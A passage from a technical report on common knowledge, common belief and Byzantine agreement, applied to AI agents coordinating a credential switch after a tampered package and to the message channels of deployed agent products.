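The standard example, from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), adds probabilities and payoffs to the coordinated attack problem. Suppose only A and B have keys that must match. There is a 49% chance that someone has tampered with the package, and only A can find out. Each agent then either keeps its old key or switches to a new one. The payoffs below follow a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about two friends who want to dine wherever their favourite chef is working.

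| | Both keep | Both switch | One switches alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package sound | 2 each | 0 each | −4 for that agent, 0 for the other |
| Package tampered with | 0 each | 2 each | −4 for that agent, 0 for the other |

A sends B an alert only if it finds tampering. After that, each agent's software automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. On average the agents send 100 messages, and in two cases out of three at least 40 arrive. After 40 deliveries, the agents have 40 levels of mutual knowledge of the tampering (E^40 p).

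They still keep their old keys, however many messages arrive:

1. If the package is sound, A keeps its key. Switching could earn A at most 0 and might cost it 4.
2. If B receives nothing, B is 99% sure that the package is sound and that A is keeping its key. So B keeps its own.
3. Suppose A has sent an alert and had no reply. Either the alert went missing, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and B's reply went missing, which had a chance of 99% × 1% = 0.99%. The probability that the alert went missing is therefore 1 / 1.99, or about 50.25%. In that case B keeps its key, by step 2. Even if B would switch in the other case, switching would earn A an average of −1.01, so A keeps its key.
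4. Suppose B has received the alert, replied and heard nothing more. B's reply is slightly more likely to have gone missing than A's answer to it, again by 50.25% to 49.75%. If the reply went missing, A keeps its key, by step 3. So B keeps its key too.

The same calculation applies to whichever agent is waiting for the next message, so neither agent switches at any level. The agents earn an average of 1.02 each, the same as if they could not communicate. If the state of the package were common knowledge, they could earn 2.

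The argument depends on a large enough penalty for switching alone. If the penalty were 1 instead of 4, A could expect to gain about 0.49 by switching without a reply, provided that B switches on receiving the alert. The argument would then stop at step 3.

### Common belief

Monderer and Samet proposed a different approximation to common knowledge in the same year, keeping the endless list of levels but replacing "knows" with "believes with at least a certain probability". The usual name is common p-belief, but this report already uses p for the tampering, so it uses r for the probability of belief. A fact is common r-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least r, everyone believes with probability at least r that everyone does, and so on without end.

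Like common knowledge, common r-belief has an equivalent definition that avoids the list. An event is r-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least r that it has happened. A fact is common r-belief if some r-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least r.

Suppose A sends B one alert and the software sends no replies. If B has the alert, B is certain of having it, and A believes with probability 0.99 that B has it. The event "B has the alert" is therefore 0.99-evident, and p is common 0.99-belief when it happens.

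This is enough for A and B to switch together. An agent that gains 2 from a joint switch and loses 4 from switching alone should switch if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Suppose A switches after sending the alert and B switches on receiving it. A is then 99% sure that B will switch, and B, on receiving the alert, is certain that A will. If B receives nothing, it keeps its key, for the reason given in step 2. Neither agent can do better by departing from this plan while the other follows it.

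In the electronic mail game, by contrast, p is never more than common 0.4975-belief. Even after 40 deliveries, when the agents have E^40 p, their common belief falls short of the two-thirds they need. Any r-evident event that supported a higher value would have to start at some number of delivered messages. At that number, the agent still waiting for a reply thinks it slightly more likely that one fewer message has arrived, in which case the event has not happened.

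In general, if each agent gains g from a joint action and loses l by acting without the others, it needs to believe with probability at least l / (l + g) that the others will act. This probability approaches 1 as l grows, which is why the coordinated attack, which allows no failures, requires common knowledge.

### One alert to three agents

Now suppose A sends separate copies of the alert to B, C and D, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of going missing. If all three arrive, B, C and D each assign probability 0.99² = 0.9801 to the other two copies having arrived. A has no evidence about whether any copy arrived, so it assigns probability 0.99³, or about 0.9703, to all three having arrived. "All have it" is therefore common 0.97-belief.

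A is 99% sure that any given recipient got its copy. Common belief is lower because it concerns all the recipients at once, but it does not shrink further at higher levels. Whenever all three copies arrive, everyone is at least 97% sure that they did, which makes their arrival an evident event. It follows that everyone is also at least 97% sure that everyone is at least 97% sure, and so on at every level.

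On a channel that delivers each message to all members or to none, with a 1% chance of none, anyone who receives the alert is certain that the others have it too. Only A has any doubt, and "all have it" is common 0.99-belief. The difference between the two arrangements grows with the size of the group:

| Recipients | Common belief with separate copies | Common belief on an all-or-none channel |
|---|---|---|
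| 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

If the action works only when everyone takes part, and the payoffs are still 2 and −4, separate copies are good enough for up to 40 recipients.

These figures assume that losses are independent. If a network fault always destroys all of A's copies or none, separate copies are as good as the shared channel. If A sends each recipient the message three times and the losses are independent, the chance that a given recipient misses all three copies is one in a million, and common belief among the four agents rises above 0.99999. Congestion can make the true level lower, because the conditions that destroyed the first copy may well destroy the next two.

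### When acknowledgements make things worse

A single acknowledgement does little harm if everyone knows the exchange ends there. Suppose B switches on receiving the alert, and A switches only on receiving B's acknowledgement. After tampering, both switch in 98.01% of cases and B switches alone in 0.99%. Without the acknowledgement, both switch in 99% of cases and A switches alone in 1%, so the acknowledgement mostly moves the risk of switching alone from A to B.

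In the electronic mail game, every message calls for a reply, so each agent is always waiting for one that might change its decision. If the reply doesn't arrive, the waiting agent becomes much less confident, and the other agent has to allow for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Binmore and Samuelson found that long exchanges do not occur if sending messages lowers a player's payoff, and that players ignore later messages if attending to them lowers it. Software can get the same benefit from a rule that lets agents use acknowledgements to decide whether to resend a message, but never whether to switch.

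If A cares only about its own payoff and receives no acknowledgement, it would rather keep its old key than obey such a rule, as step 3 showed. But A should switch if both agents care about their total payoff and B switches on receiving the alert. Switching without a reply then gives an average total of −0.02, while keeping the old key gives −1.99, because B may be switching alone. A team with a shared goal therefore has a reason to stick to a simple plan, but it still has to agree on the plan first. If each agent expects the other always to keep its key, neither can gain by switching.

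Who sends the messages also matters. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces the informed player with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If messages fail rarely enough for the given payoffs, the players can choose the riskier and more rewarding action. For example, if each message independently has a 1% chance of being lost, an agent that hears from the mediator is 99% sure that the other has heard too. *Faulty Communication* finds, however, that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when more than two players meet publicly in groups but never all together.

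### Random coordinated attack

So far, each message has had a fixed chance of being lost. A more cautious assumption is that an adversary chooses which messages are lost. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) study this case in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, building on an algorithm that Varghese and Lynch published in 1996.

The agents are reliable and follow the full-information protocol for R rounds, with a link between every pair. Each agent starts either ready to switch credentials or not. If any agent is not ready, nobody may switch. If all are ready and every message arrives, all must switch. In every other case they may switch or not, but the chance that they disagree must stay below a set limit. The adversary decides in advance who is ready and which messages are lost, possibly all of them, but it can't see the agents' random choices.

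The algorithm relies on levels of knowledge. An agent starts at level 0 and reaches level 1 once it has heard from everyone, directly or through others. It reaches level 2 once it knows that all the others have reached level 1, and so on. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that these levels correspond exactly to nested knowledge. If φ describes which agents were ready at the start, an agent at level m knows E^(m−1) φ but does not know E^m φ.

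One agent secretly picks a random whole number k from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. After the last round, an agent switches if it knows k, knows that everyone was ready, and has reached level k or higher. Any two agents' levels differ by at most one. If some have reached level 7 and the rest level 6, they disagree only if k is 7. The adversary can make the levels differ but does not know k, so the chance of disagreement is at most 1/R.

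No algorithm can do better. Varghese and Lynch had shown only that the chance must be at least 1/(R + 1), and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raise this to 1/R. The reasoning resembles the earlier proofs that remove messages one at a time. For two agents it goes as follows, with ε as the largest chance of disagreement:

1. If both are ready and every message arrives, A is certain to switch.
2. Suppose B misses the message in the last round. A can't tell, so it is still certain to switch. B must then switch with probability at least 1 − ε, or the two would disagree too often.
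3. B would not notice if A had also missed the messages in the last two rounds. So B's probability of switching is the same in that case, and A's is at least 1 − 2ε.
4. Each further step goes back one round and costs at most another ε. After R steps, one of the agents has received nothing at all. It must not switch, because the other might not be ready. The probability has fallen from 1 to 0 in R steps of at most ε, so ε is at least 1/R.

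With one round, the adversary can guarantee that the agents disagree. The lowest achievable chance of disagreement is 10% with 10 rounds, 1% with 100 rounds, and 0.1% with 1,000 rounds. Extra levels have some value here, but each one takes a round and lowers that chance only slightly.

If messages are lost independently 1% of the time, a single unacknowledged alert has only a 1% chance of failing to arrive, and each resend makes failure a hundred times less likely. The guarantee involving k instead requires that losses not depend on the value of k. Faults such as congestion meet this condition, but an attacker who can read messages might learn k and cut the network off at exactly that level, which would break the guarantee.

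Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider a network in which at least one message gets through in every round. Their lower limit on the chance of disagreement is then much smaller, a constant divided by 3^R. They have not shown that any algorithm reaches it.

### The price of each level in calls

Even when no messages are lost, reaching higher levels of knowledge takes more messages. The gossip schedule described earlier, from Herzig and Maffre's *How to share knowledge by gossiping* (2017), brings n agents to level k in (k + 1)(n − 2) two-way calls. It works for four or more agents if two of them can each call all the others. Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016) prove in *Simple epistemic planning* that no schedule can use fewer calls.

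When a call completes a level, only the two callers learn that the level is complete. Each later call can inform at most one of the other n − 2 agents, so the next level takes at least n − 2 further calls.

Agents need only slightly more one-way messages, such as emails, than calls. The sender learns nothing by sending, so each level takes n − 1 messages, and reaching level k takes (k + 1)(n − 1) in total. For four agents, the first three levels take 6, 9 and 12 messages. A hundred agents need 1,078 calls or 1,089 messages to reach level 10.

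These counts apply when every agent has a secret and all the secrets must become known. The counts can be lower for a single alert. Cooper and colleagues give a business example where level 2 is enough. Each partner's secret is their agreement to a contract, and nobody may authorise spending until they know that all the others know that everyone has agreed.

The layout of the network makes little difference to the number of calls. Agents arranged in a line can reach any level of knowledge with one call more than the minimum. If several pairs can talk at the same time, four agents reach level k in k + 1 steps. Eight agents need 2k + 1 steps, while seven need 3k + 1, because an odd number leaves at least one agent without a partner in every step.

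### Acting when enough others will

Some joint actions, such as a boycott of a compromised supplier, need only a certain number of agents to take part. In Chwe's model of such actions, each member of a network has a threshold, as in the protest on the Facebook-like site, and counts itself towards that threshold. Members know their neighbours' thresholds and which of their neighbours are linked to each other.

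The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two networks, each with four members and four links. Every member has a threshold of three. In the first network, the links form a square, A–B–C–D–A. Everyone can see that at least three members are willing to join a group of three, but nobody joins. A does not know C's threshold and must allow for the possibility that C would never take part. In that case B, who cannot see D's threshold, could not count on a third participant and would stay out. A therefore stays out, and the others do so for the same reason.

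The second network links A, B and C to one another and links D only to C. A, B and C have common knowledge that three members are willing, so all three join. D sees only C's threshold and stays out. Moving one link makes the failed boycott succeed, although in both networks at least three members know that enough are willing.

Participants therefore don't all need to be linked to each other, and which extra links help most depends on the thresholds. Links between close friends tend to form small, tightly linked groups, which help when a few participants are enough to begin. Links between acquaintances spread information further and work better when thresholds are high.

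### Agreement without common knowledge

Agents can also reach the same opinion without knowing that they share it. Common knowledge of estimates rules out disagreement, by Aumann's theorem, but agreement does not imply common knowledge. In 1990 Parikh and Krasucki studied groups whose members repeatedly tell one another their current estimates in pairs. If everyone's information keeps reaching everyone else, directly or through others, the estimates eventually become equal, but the agreement need not be common knowledge.

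Suppose the agents on the line A–B–C–D exchange estimates of the probability of tampering until all four estimates are 90%. B has heard this figure from A and C but nothing from D, and A has heard only from B. Unless the agents can work out the estimates they haven't heard from the protocol, none of them knows that all four agree.

This agreement is enough if each agent only has to decide whether to stop installing the package, but for the credential switch, A also needs some assurance about D. Tests that count how often language models settle on the same answer likewise measure agreement, not common knowledge.

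### Does anyone need common knowledge?

The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that people never have common knowledge, even of what they see together. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Alice and Bob look at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. They seem to have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But people perceive heights only approximately, so Alice cannot rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob could not rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on. The chain eventually reaches a case in which the mast is no taller than 100 cm.

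Immerman replies that people often know of gaps that break such a chain. If Alice and Bob knew that someone had stolen every mast between 100 and 300 cm, the argument would fail. Text messages have such gaps, since no series of tiny differences connects version number 4.1.2 in an alert to any other version number. Delivery times have no such gaps, and a language model's impression of how serious an alert sounds may have none either.

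Lederman also denies that coordination requires common knowledge. He traces the paradoxes to the assumption that the players have common knowledge that they are rational. In the electronic mail game, suppose B thinks there is some chance that A switches whenever it finds tampering, whether or not a reply comes. With the payoffs above, a chance of about 34% is enough to make step 4 of the argument fail. B can then switch when it receives the alert, and A can switch when it receives B's first reply. Thomason objects to Lederman's notion of commonsense rationality and wants an account of how people actually reason their way to shared attitudes.

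Common knowledge of rationality can leave everyone worse off. In one game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players take turns to end the game or let it continue, for up to four moves. If they trusted each other to continue, they could expect 3 each. But whoever moves last would do better to end the game, so the other player should end it one move earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, so the first player should end the game immediately, and both get 1. Players who are less sure how the other reasons may do better. But a plan that works only because the agents misjudge each other may fail once they know each other well.

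A more general concern is that common knowledge is too strict a requirement to matter in practice. If any member of a group has the slightest doubt that a fact is common knowledge, it isn't, and real agents can nearly always find some reason for doubt. Two generals with sensible payoffs also don't need common knowledge, since common belief can be enough for them.

This is a fair objection to the idea that coordination is impossible without common knowledge, but it doesn't refute the impossibility theorems, which concern plans that must never fail. Whether a channel is good enough depends on how much a failure loses. If a lone switch loses 33 times as much as a joint switch gains, A's separate alerts to B, C and D are no longer quite good enough, while the all-or-none channel is good enough for losses up to 99 times the gain.

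Agents that often work together can also predict one another from experience. If all the others have switched after 970 of A's last 1,000 alerts, A can compare that 97% with the two-thirds it needs, without working out who knows what. The record is less useful after an update to one agent's underlying model, or in an emergency unlike any the team has faced.

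## What changes when some agents fail or lie

The earlier results assumed that messages are true and, for the most part, that every agent follows its protocol. Real agents crash, lose messages or fall under an attacker's control. A single faulty agent can leave the others with different information, even when every link delivers its messages on time. The others can still agree, but they may need extra rounds of messages. If some agents lie, agreement also requires more agents, better-connected channels or signatures.

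### Agents that stop, omit messages or lie

The mildest fault is a crash, after which the agent sends nothing more. An agent can crash partway through sending its messages, so A's alert might reach B but not C or D. An agent with an omission fault keeps running but fails to send or receive some of its messages. For example, a language-model agent might lose an alert because its context is full.

A Byzantine agent can do anything, including telling B one thing and C another, a behavior researchers call equivocation. The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in which some of the generals are traitors. A Byzantine agent doesn't have to intend to deceive. For example, a language model might misread an alert about version 4.1.2 and tell the other agents that it concerns version 4.2.1.

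Throughout this section, at most t agents are faulty, and this limit is common knowledge. The guarantees no longer apply if more than t agents are faulty.

### Common belief among the non-faulty agents

If D has crashed, the four agents can no longer gain common knowledge of an alert, because D's record no longer changes. A, B and C may only need to coordinate with agents that still work, but they may not know for certain which agents those are. An agent may not even know whether it is itself faulty, since it may not notice that its outgoing messages aren't arriving.

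The definition in van der Meyden's *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) allows for this. Let N be the set of non-faulty agents, which can differ from one possible situation to another. Agent i believes φ if it knows that φ is true provided that i itself is non-faulty:

B_i φ = K_i(i is in N → φ)

A statement is common belief among the set N of non-faulty agents if every member of N believes it, every member of N believes that every member of N believes it, and so on without end. In the picture of dots and lines, a line labelled B now counts only if B is non-faulty at both ends. Unlike common r-belief, common belief among the non-faulty agents involves no probabilities. If at least one agent is non-faulty, any statement that is common belief among the non-faulty agents is true.

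Suppose now that p is "D is compromised", that at most one agent is faulty, and that non-faulty agents post only what they know. A posts p on a reliable channel that all four agents share. B still does not know p, because A may be compromised and have accused D falsely. But everyone can work out that A or D is faulty, and that everyone else can work this out too, so "A or D is faulty" is common belief among the non-faulty agents. Since at most one agent is faulty, B and C must be non-faulty. They can safely isolate both A and D, though they lose one good agent by doing so.

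If B has its own evidence and posts a second accusation, at least one of the two accusers is non-faulty, so D must be compromised. Then p itself is common belief among A, B and C, whatever D replies.

A, B and C can still reach common belief with D on the channel, but the alert also warns D. If the alert gives the time of the credential switch, D knows how long the old keys will work. A and B could instead accuse D on a channel that only A, B and C share, which would give them the same common belief without warning D. The agents don't know in advance who will be compromised, so they would need four such channels, each leaving out a different agent.

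With only one accuser, the smaller channel is worse. If A is lying, D is non-faulty and has heard nothing. B cannot rule this out, so the non-faulty agents do not even have common belief that A or D is faulty.

### Why simultaneous action can take t + 1 rounds

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*, Dwork and Moses (1986) worked out when agents that may crash can act simultaneously. The agents have a shared clock and a limit on message delivery time, so they can exchange messages in rounds. Each agent starts with a value, such as "my check passed" or "my check failed". The agents that have not crashed must all choose the same value in the same round, and some agent must have started with that value. This task is called Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, even when the only faults are crashes.

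By the same argument as for Proposition 4, whenever the non-faulty agents decide, they have common belief that they are deciding and that some agent started with the chosen value. Conversely, they can decide as soon as they have common belief that some agent started with a particular value. If they follow this rule and send their whole records in every round, no other protocol lets them decide sooner under any pattern of crashes.

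Suppose at most one of the four agents can crash, and A's alert reaches everyone in round 1. As far as B knows, A may have crashed after writing to B alone. In that case, C has heard nothing and cannot rule out that the package is sound, so p is not yet common belief. In round 2, B, C and D all forward the alert. If A did crash, nobody else can, so all these messages arrive. By the end of round 2, every survivor must have the alert, and all of them know this.

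If two agents can crash, B might also crash after telling only C, so the agents need a third round. Each crash can delay the alert to some agents by one more round, but with at most t crashes, at least one of any t + 1 rounds must be free of crashes. In that round all surviving agents receive the same messages, so they have the same information from then on.

If up to t of n agents can crash, the agents never need more rounds than the smaller of t + 1 and n − 1, and they need that many when nobody crashes. The task is no quicker when agents can lie. According to *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols*, any solution that handles up to t failures needs at least t + 1 message delays in the worst case.

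Early crashes can let the surviving agents decide sooner. Suppose up to three of ten agents may crash. If none crashes, the agents need four rounds to decide. If three crash in round 1 before sending anything, the survivors notice and know that no more crashes can happen, so they can decide at the end of round 2.

Dwork and Moses call the number of rounds saved the "waste". It equals the largest value of d − k over all rounds k, where d is the number of crashes the survivors could detect by combining their records at the end of round k. Here the waste is 3 − 1 = 2. An adversary could have prolonged the doubt by causing one crash per round instead.

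### When agents send or remember less

Sending whole records is often impractical, because the records grow exponentially. If agents can lose both incoming and outgoing messages, finding the earliest moment to decide also takes NP-hard computations, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, therefore asked how soon agents that may crash can decide if they exchange or remember less:

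| What the agents keep track of | When they can decide together |
|---|---|
| The set of starting values they have heard of | After t + 1 or n − 1 rounds, whichever is smaller |
| The same, plus how many messages were missing in the latest round | No sooner, unless an agent hears from nobody else |
| The same, plus the missing-message counts for all earlier rounds | No further gain |
| The set of values, plus an estimate of the waste that they send to one another | At most one round later than with whole records |

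Remembering more helps agents little unless they also share the right information. Adding one number to each message saves almost as much time as sending whole records does.

Van der Meyden proves more generally that, with any kind of message that reveals nothing about agents' decisions, agents can do no better than to decide as soon as they have the required common belief. If messages reveal that an agent has decided, another protocol can sometimes be faster.

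In one example, up to three of four agents (A, B, C and D) may be faulty, and agents also send messages to themselves. In round 1, the messages to A from A, B and C go missing, so A learns that these three are faulty. Under the rule, an agent decides immediately once it knows it is faulty, and in this protocol it then sends only a signal that it is still running, so D never learns of the faults and cannot decide in round 3. If A instead continues as normal, D learns that it is the only non-faulty agent and can decide in round 3. The rule also governs what faulty agents do, so it is unsuitable when some of them are malicious.

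Agents can reach agreement much more easily if they may change their minds. *A Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Solving Stabilizing Agreement* (Cignarale, Felber and Rincon Galeana, 2024) describes two kingdoms that must eventually settle on a common name, while a dragon eats at most one of the two messengers travelling between them. The kingdoms can never make a final decision together, but they can settle on a name by revising their choices.

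For this, it is enough that everything some agent learns about the starting values eventually reaches E^2, where everyone knows that everyone knows it. Each agent then applies the same fixed rule to the values it knows everyone knows. The four agents could use this method to settle on a clean version of the package, but not to switch credentials simultaneously.

### Three agents and one liar

Suppose A tells B and C whether to switch credentials, and one of the three may be lying. If B and C are both non-faulty, they must do the same thing. If A is non-faulty, any non-faulty recipient must do what A says.

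With pairwise links, A can tell B to switch keys and C to keep its old one. C truthfully reports to B that A said "keep". B cannot distinguish this from the case where A told both to switch and C is lying. B would have to switch in that case, so it switches here too. By the same reasoning, C keeps its key, because A might have told both to keep and B might be lying. B and C therefore act differently, although neither is faulty. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that no protocol for three agents with ordinary messages can avoid this.

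Now suppose the three agents share a channel that shows every message to all of them. B and C see the same order from A and can both obey it. C can still claim that A said something else, but B has the original message and can ignore the claim. If A posts two contradictory orders, B and C see them in the same sequence and can both follow the first.

Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, observe that equivocation requires three parties, a liar and two agents who receive different messages. The smallest channel that can prevent it therefore has three members, and it must show both recipients the same text. If the liar can edit a message after one recipient has read it but before the other has, the two can still receive different messages.

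### How many agents and links are enough

If one of four agents with pairwise links lies, the honest ones can still agree on what to do. A sends its order to B, C and D, and each of them tells the other two what it heard. Each then follows the majority of the three versions it has, or a default if there is no majority. If D is lying, B has the true order from both A and C, which outvotes D's version. If A is lying, B, C and D all report accurately what they heard, so they have the same three versions and do the same thing.

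Lamport and colleagues show that agents with pairwise links can tolerate t liars only if there are more than 3t agents. This follows from the fact that three agents cannot tolerate one liar. For example, if six agents could tolerate two liars, then three computers that each ran two of the agents could tolerate one lying computer.

A time window helped with uncertain delays, but it does not remove this requirement. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. Suppose three generals could do this despite one traitor. A commander could then send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who received a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who received 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant who received a time in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided.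 This would solve the original problem, which is impossible for three generals when one is a traitor.

If some agents have no direct link, the layout of the network matters too. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose failure can cut some of the others off from each other. (If all n agents have direct links, it is n − 1.) *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) cites the classical result that, with pairwise links, consensus despite up to t liars requires more than 3t agents and a connectivity of at least 2t + 1, and that these conditions are also sufficient. Any two agents then have 2t + 1 routes between them that share no intermediate agent. If a sender uses all these routes, t liars can corrupt at most t copies of its message, so most copies are correct.

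The line and the star have a connectivity of only 1, so they cannot tolerate even one liar. Four agents need all six links.

#### Channels for small groups

Considine, Fitzi and colleagues (2005), in *Byzantine Agreement Given Partial Broadcast*, add a channel for every set of b agents. Suppose h of the n agents are non-faulty. All the non-faulty agents can then agree on what any given agent said if and only if

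2n/h < b + 1

For ten agents, this gives the following limits:

| Members per channel | Liars that ten agents can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 |

Considine, Levin and Metcalf, in *Byzantine Agreement with Faulty Majority using Bounded Broadcast*, explain where the limit comes from. To defeat every protocol, an adversary arranges the agents in a ring of b + 1 clusters, so that no channel reaches all of them. It feeds two versions of the sender's message into the ring from opposite directions. Somewhere two adjacent clusters must disagree, and the adversary arranges for the non-faulty agents to be there. Any two adjacent clusters must therefore have room for all h non-faulty agents. Adding up the sizes of all b + 1 adjacent pairs counts each agent twice, so the attack needs at least (b + 1)h/2 agents in total.

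Agents can agree on what someone said without agreeing on whether it is true. If five of ten agents report tampering, five report none, and all ten follow the protocol, no one can tell from the messages alone which five are lying. A majority vote is reliable only if more than half the agents are non-faulty.

Ten agents have 120 possible three-member channels but may not need them all. Jaffe and colleagues give bounds on how many are necessary. They also prove that checking whether a particular set of channels is enough is co-NP-complete, so a fast general test for large networks is unlikely.

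#### Messages that all neighbours hear

Khan and colleagues study networks in which all of a sender's neighbours receive the same message. The agents can then tolerate t liars if and only if each agent has at least 2t neighbours and the network's connectivity is at least ⌊3t/2⌋ + 1. A ring of four agents, for example, can tolerate one liar.

Agents benefit from overhearing their neighbours. Suppose five agents form the ring A–B–C–D–E–A, at most one is faulty, and A sends D a message both through B and C and through E. If C alters the message, D gets two conflicting versions. B hears the altered version too, because it is C's neighbour, and reports C to A. A cannot tell whether C changed the message or B is accusing C falsely, but one of them must be faulty. E is therefore not faulty, and A can trust whatever D sends through E.

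The requirements rise with the number of faulty agents that can still tell different neighbours different things. If two agents may be faulty, five agents are enough when neither can do this, six when one can, and seven when both can.

### What signatures add

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it since. If A signs one order telling B to switch keys and another telling C to keep its key, B and C can show each other the orders. They then have proof that A contradicted itself, and both can fall back on an agreed default, such as keeping the old key. If A is non-faulty, C cannot forge a conflicting order from A.

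With signatures, agents can agree on what any of them said despite any number of liars. This requires a public-key infrastructure, meaning the agents already have reliable copies of one another's public keys (Katz, 2021, *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*). *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting* (2026) examines the intermediate case, in which only some agents have registered keys.

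A compromised agent can sign a false alarm, so a signature doesn't prove that a message is true. If the tampered package has leaked the agents' signing keys, an attacker can also sign in their names. Signatures can't make an agent pass on an alert or keep it from crashing, so simultaneous action can still take t + 1 rounds. Agents who receive signed private messages must compare them to discover a contradiction, whereas a shared channel shows everyone the same message at once.

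### False alarms reach everyone too

A shared channel prevents A from sending different messages to different agents, but A can still send everyone the same false message. If A posts a false alert, the others gain common belief that A reported tampering, but not that tampering took place. They will still all switch if their instructions are to switch whenever they see an alert.

For the credential switch, a shared channel may be better than private alerts, which a liar could use to make only some agents switch. For stopping an installation, where agents can safely act alone, a shared channel offers less protection and lets a liar halt everyone's work with one message.

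Requiring t + 1 reports from different agents before raising an alarm reduces this risk, because at least one report must come from a non-faulty agent. Khan and colleagues use the same number in one of their algorithms, where t + 1 identical reports by separate routes establish what a faulty agent sent. Liars can also stay silent, so at least 2t + 1 agents must be able to check for tampering themselves to ensure that t + 1 non-faulty agents can report.

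Even non-faulty agents can make mistakes. Suppose each of the four agents checks the package independently, detects real tampering 90% of the time and reports tampering in 1% of sound packages. The table compares the group's error rates when all four report what they find and when one is a liar that does whatever is most harmful:

| Reports required | False alarm, no liar | Missed tampering, no liar | False alarm, one liar | Missed tampering, one liar |
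|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.0004% | 5.2% | 0.03% | 27% |

The agents can use different thresholds for different responses. A short pause in installing the package does little harm, so one report may be enough. For the credential switch, two may be better, even though the agents may have to wait longer for the second.

The figures depend heavily on the agents' errors being independent. Four copies of one language model that read the same misleading text may all make the same mistake, so their four reports could provide little more evidence than one. If C just forwards A's alert, that adds no evidence and doesn't count as a second report. If only A can detect the tampering, a rule requiring two reports would block every true alert.

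A can avoid this problem by including evidence that the others can check. If the alert gives the package's checksum and says where the publisher lists the correct one, B can compare the two and no longer has to trust A. An accusation such as "D is compromised" may be much harder to check this way.

Agents that require several reports before acting still need a shared channel or an agreement protocol. Suppose the agents need two reports to switch keys, and A truthfully reports tampering to everyone over pairwise links. D, the liar, sends a second report to B but not to C. B has two reports and switches, while C has only one and keeps its old key. On a shared channel, B and C would have seen the same reports and made the same decision.

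## What channels deployed AI agent systems provide

In 2026, AI agents share information through a lead agent, direct messages, group chats, or databases and folders that they can all read. None of these channels, as their developers document them, puts an alert into every agent's context (the text its language model works from) at the same moment or by a set time. Designers who want timed or probable common knowledge have to add something, such as a deadline.

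When the alert becomes part of an agent's record also depends on which part of the agent acts on it. If ordinary code switches the credentials, the alert counts once it reaches that code. If the language model decides whether to switch them, the alert counts only once it is in the model's context.

### A lead and its workers

In the simplest arrangement, a lead agent gives each worker a task and gets a report back. *CoAct-1* (2025) describes such a system for operating a computer. An orchestrator splits the user's request into subtasks for two workers, one that writes code and one that uses the graphical interface. The workers do not see each other's conversations. The orchestrator keeps the goal and the workers' summaries and screenshots, but the system clears a worker's memory after each subtask.

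This is a star network with the lead at its hub. If one worker reports tampering, the other receives the report only if the lead forwards it, and loses it when the subtask ends, so the lead would have to repeat the report in every new assignment.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has a similar arrangement called subagents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that each subagent returns its result to the agent that started it, although some can also message each other.

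### Direct messages

Claude Code can also run a team of sessions, though this feature is experimental and off by default. One session leads the team and starts the others, called teammates. Any teammate can message any other by name, so the communication hypergraph consists of all pairs. An agent must message each recipient separately to reach everyone because the team has no group message. Teammates can look up who else is on the team in a file that Claude Code updates as members join or leave.

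In Claude Code, each agent has an inbox, a file on the user's computer. Claude Code reports a message as sent once it has written the message to the recipient's inbox, and reports an error if it cannot. The sender does not learn whether the recipient has read the message, and Anthropic gives no maximum delay. In "auto mode", a classifier also checks messages between agents, and any message it blocks never arrives.

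In August 2026, Anthropic added messages between Claude Code sessions that do not belong to a team (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, a busy agent reads a message between two tool calls, and an idle agent starts a new turn to read it. If agent B has just started a ten-minute test, an alert from agent A may therefore wait ten minutes.

Depending on the settings, the receiving session delivers a message, holds it for the user's approval or refuses it. By default, a held message usually expires after five minutes. Claude Code tells only some senders what happened to their messages. Before version 2.1.236, when messages were sent in a rapid burst, it could report them as sent even though the receiving session had dropped them.

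Sending an alert several times may help very little here, because a session that refuses the first copy will refuse the others as well.

Some products let the sender choose when a message arrives. GitHub's developer kit for Copilot, a coding assistant, offers an "immediate" mode, which inserts a message into the agent's current turn, and an "enqueue" mode, which holds it until the turn ends. A queued alert could wait as long as the recipient's current task takes.

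### Agents from different companies

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is an open standard that lets agents from different developers assign each other tasks. Google published it in 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that more than 150 organizations support the protocol. A client requests a task and a server carries it out. The client can follow the task's progress but does not see the server's tools, memory or plans.

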